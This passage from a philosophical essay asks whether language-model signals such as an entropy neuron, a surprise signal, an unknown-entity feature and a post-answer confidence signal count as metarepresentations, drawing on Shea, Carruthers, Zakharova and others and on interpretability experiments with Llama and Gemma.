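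The closest match to the dopamine signal in a language model occurs during training. For each token of text, the training program compares the probability p that the model gave that token with 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, so if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.4, the program pushes its logit up in proportion to an error of 0.6, the same figure as in Shea's example. Shea's argument would apply naturally to this error. But the error belongs to the training program and is absent when the finished model answers a question. Many such errors shaped the entropy neuron, but that doesn't make the neuron an error signal, any more than a clockmaker's past failures would make a clock one.

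The surprise signal in Llama 3.1 70B is the best counterpart during ordinary use to the errors that Pain and Mann discuss, because it follows a particular prediction. The signal reflects how improbable the latest token was and affects how certain the model's next prediction is.

### When a claim about the world explains just as much

Every candidate faces the same objection. For each content about the model, there seems to be one about the world that would explain the same behaviour. "I am uncertain" becomes "the next word is unpredictable here", "I don't know this person" becomes "this name is rare", and "my answer was a guess" becomes "this answer is probably wrong". If the two always explain the model's behaviour equally well, the self-directed content adds nothing to the explanation.

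Restating a signal's content as a claim about the world doesn't always work, as the reward example shows. There the restatement was "better than usual", and it failed because the animal's estimate of the average can differ from the true average. When they differ, the signal follows the estimate, and the animal succeeds because it does. In general, such a restatement fails when two conditions hold: the signal changes with the system's own state while the relevant facts about the world stay the same, and later processes work well because of that change.

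Surprise illustrates the first condition. If one model gave a word a probability of 0.9 and another gave the same word 0.1, their surprise would be 0.11 and 2.30 nats. A signal that followed these values couldn't just mean "this word is unusual", because the word is equally unusual for both. Changing the restatement to "unusual for a reader with this model's expectations" would fit both values, but it would then be partly about the model's expectations and not only about the world.

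The entropy neuron is active in repeated text, which is evidence against interpreting its signal as either "the next word is unpredictable here" or "I am uncertain." So the failure of the first interpretation, which is about the text, doesn't support the second, which is about the model itself.

The restatement explains the unknown-entity feature and its companion at least as well. "This name is familiar" and "I know the answer" both explain why the model wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, but the first also explains why the same kind of signal appears before the question has specified which fact to give.

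The post-answer confidence signal is harder to restate as a claim about the world. "The answer 'Sydney' is wrong" could be restated as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", but the swapping experiments showed that the signal can also lower the rating of an answer to a different question, where a belief about Australia would be irrelevant. Its content must therefore be more general, such as "this answer is probably wrong".

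That content is correct only if what the answer states is false or likely to be false, so the signal would be a metarepresentation by Shea's criterion, like a remark about the price on a tag. But the answer is a piece of text, and another model may have written it. The definition used so far requires the signal to be about a representation inside the system, and nothing yet shows that it is.

Carruthers could still object. On his view, confidence is the strength of a belief, not something that the belief or any other state represents. Moving the activity would then change how strong a belief is without changing what is represented. But Gemma stores this strength separately, just after the answer, and later layers retrieve it from there to produce a rating. Ordinary beliefs can be strong or weak without a separate marker of their strength. It is not obvious whether such a marker is about the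 belief it marks, and more experiments on Gemma may not settle the question.

Steering experiments need careful interpretation. Shea points out that explanations of behaviour by brain lesions or priming appeal to properties of the vehicles, not to their contents. Steering with a vector that has twice the norm of the residual stream may be a similar case. It shows how the model behaves when forced into an unusual state, which can be quite different from what the signal contributes when the model succeeds or fails at an ordinary question.

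### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about words

One way to sort these disputes is to ask which would remain even if both sides knew the results of every experiment proposed so far. Those are probably about what "representation" should mean.

| Signal | Question about the model | Question about the word |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron | Does its activity follow overconfidence when the text stays the same? | Can a signal represent anything if only a fixed rescaling step responds to it? |
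| Unknown-entity feature | Does it follow missing facts when familiarity stays the same? | Is "this matches nothing in memory" about memory if the model has no concept of memory? |
| Post-answer confidence signal | Does it change with who gave the answer, or with how the model arrived at it? | Is a separate marker of a belief's strength about that belief? |

The philosophers discussed here disagree mainly about the right-hand column. Shea and Proust could accept the same description of a monitoring signal and still disagree about whether to call it metarepresentational. Carruthers and Shea disagree partly about facts, because Carruthers's explanation of opting out implies a prediction that could turn out to be false.

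A very liberal definition can also obscure the factual questions. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova criticises François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's account of introspection. On their account, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour, even if it does not represent them as mental. She argues that this covers self-regulation in many systems that plainly do not introspect. Her objection is strongest if "represents" means only "responds to". If it has Shea's stricter meaning, much self-regulation does not count as introspection, including that of the mercury in the clock.

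Zakharova argues that introspection requires a persistent subject and leaves no room for mistakes about whose state one is judging. The confidence signal would fail the second requirement, because the same words in the same prompt produce the same activity whoever wrote them. But a state can be about a representation in the system without presenting that representation as the system's own. A reward prediction error doesn't identify a subject either, and Shea's argument that it is a metarepresentation doesn't require it to.

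Pain and Mann think philosophers should not look for a single definition, because different explanations in cognitive science use different notions of representation. For language models, which notion to use depends on what one wants to explain. An engineer who wants to predict when a model will invent an answer needs to know whether a feature follows familiarity or missing facts, and can ignore the right-hand column. Someone who wants to know whether a model meets Rosenthal's condition for consciousness needs that column too, because even a signal that followed missing facts perfectly might not ascribe anything to the model itself.
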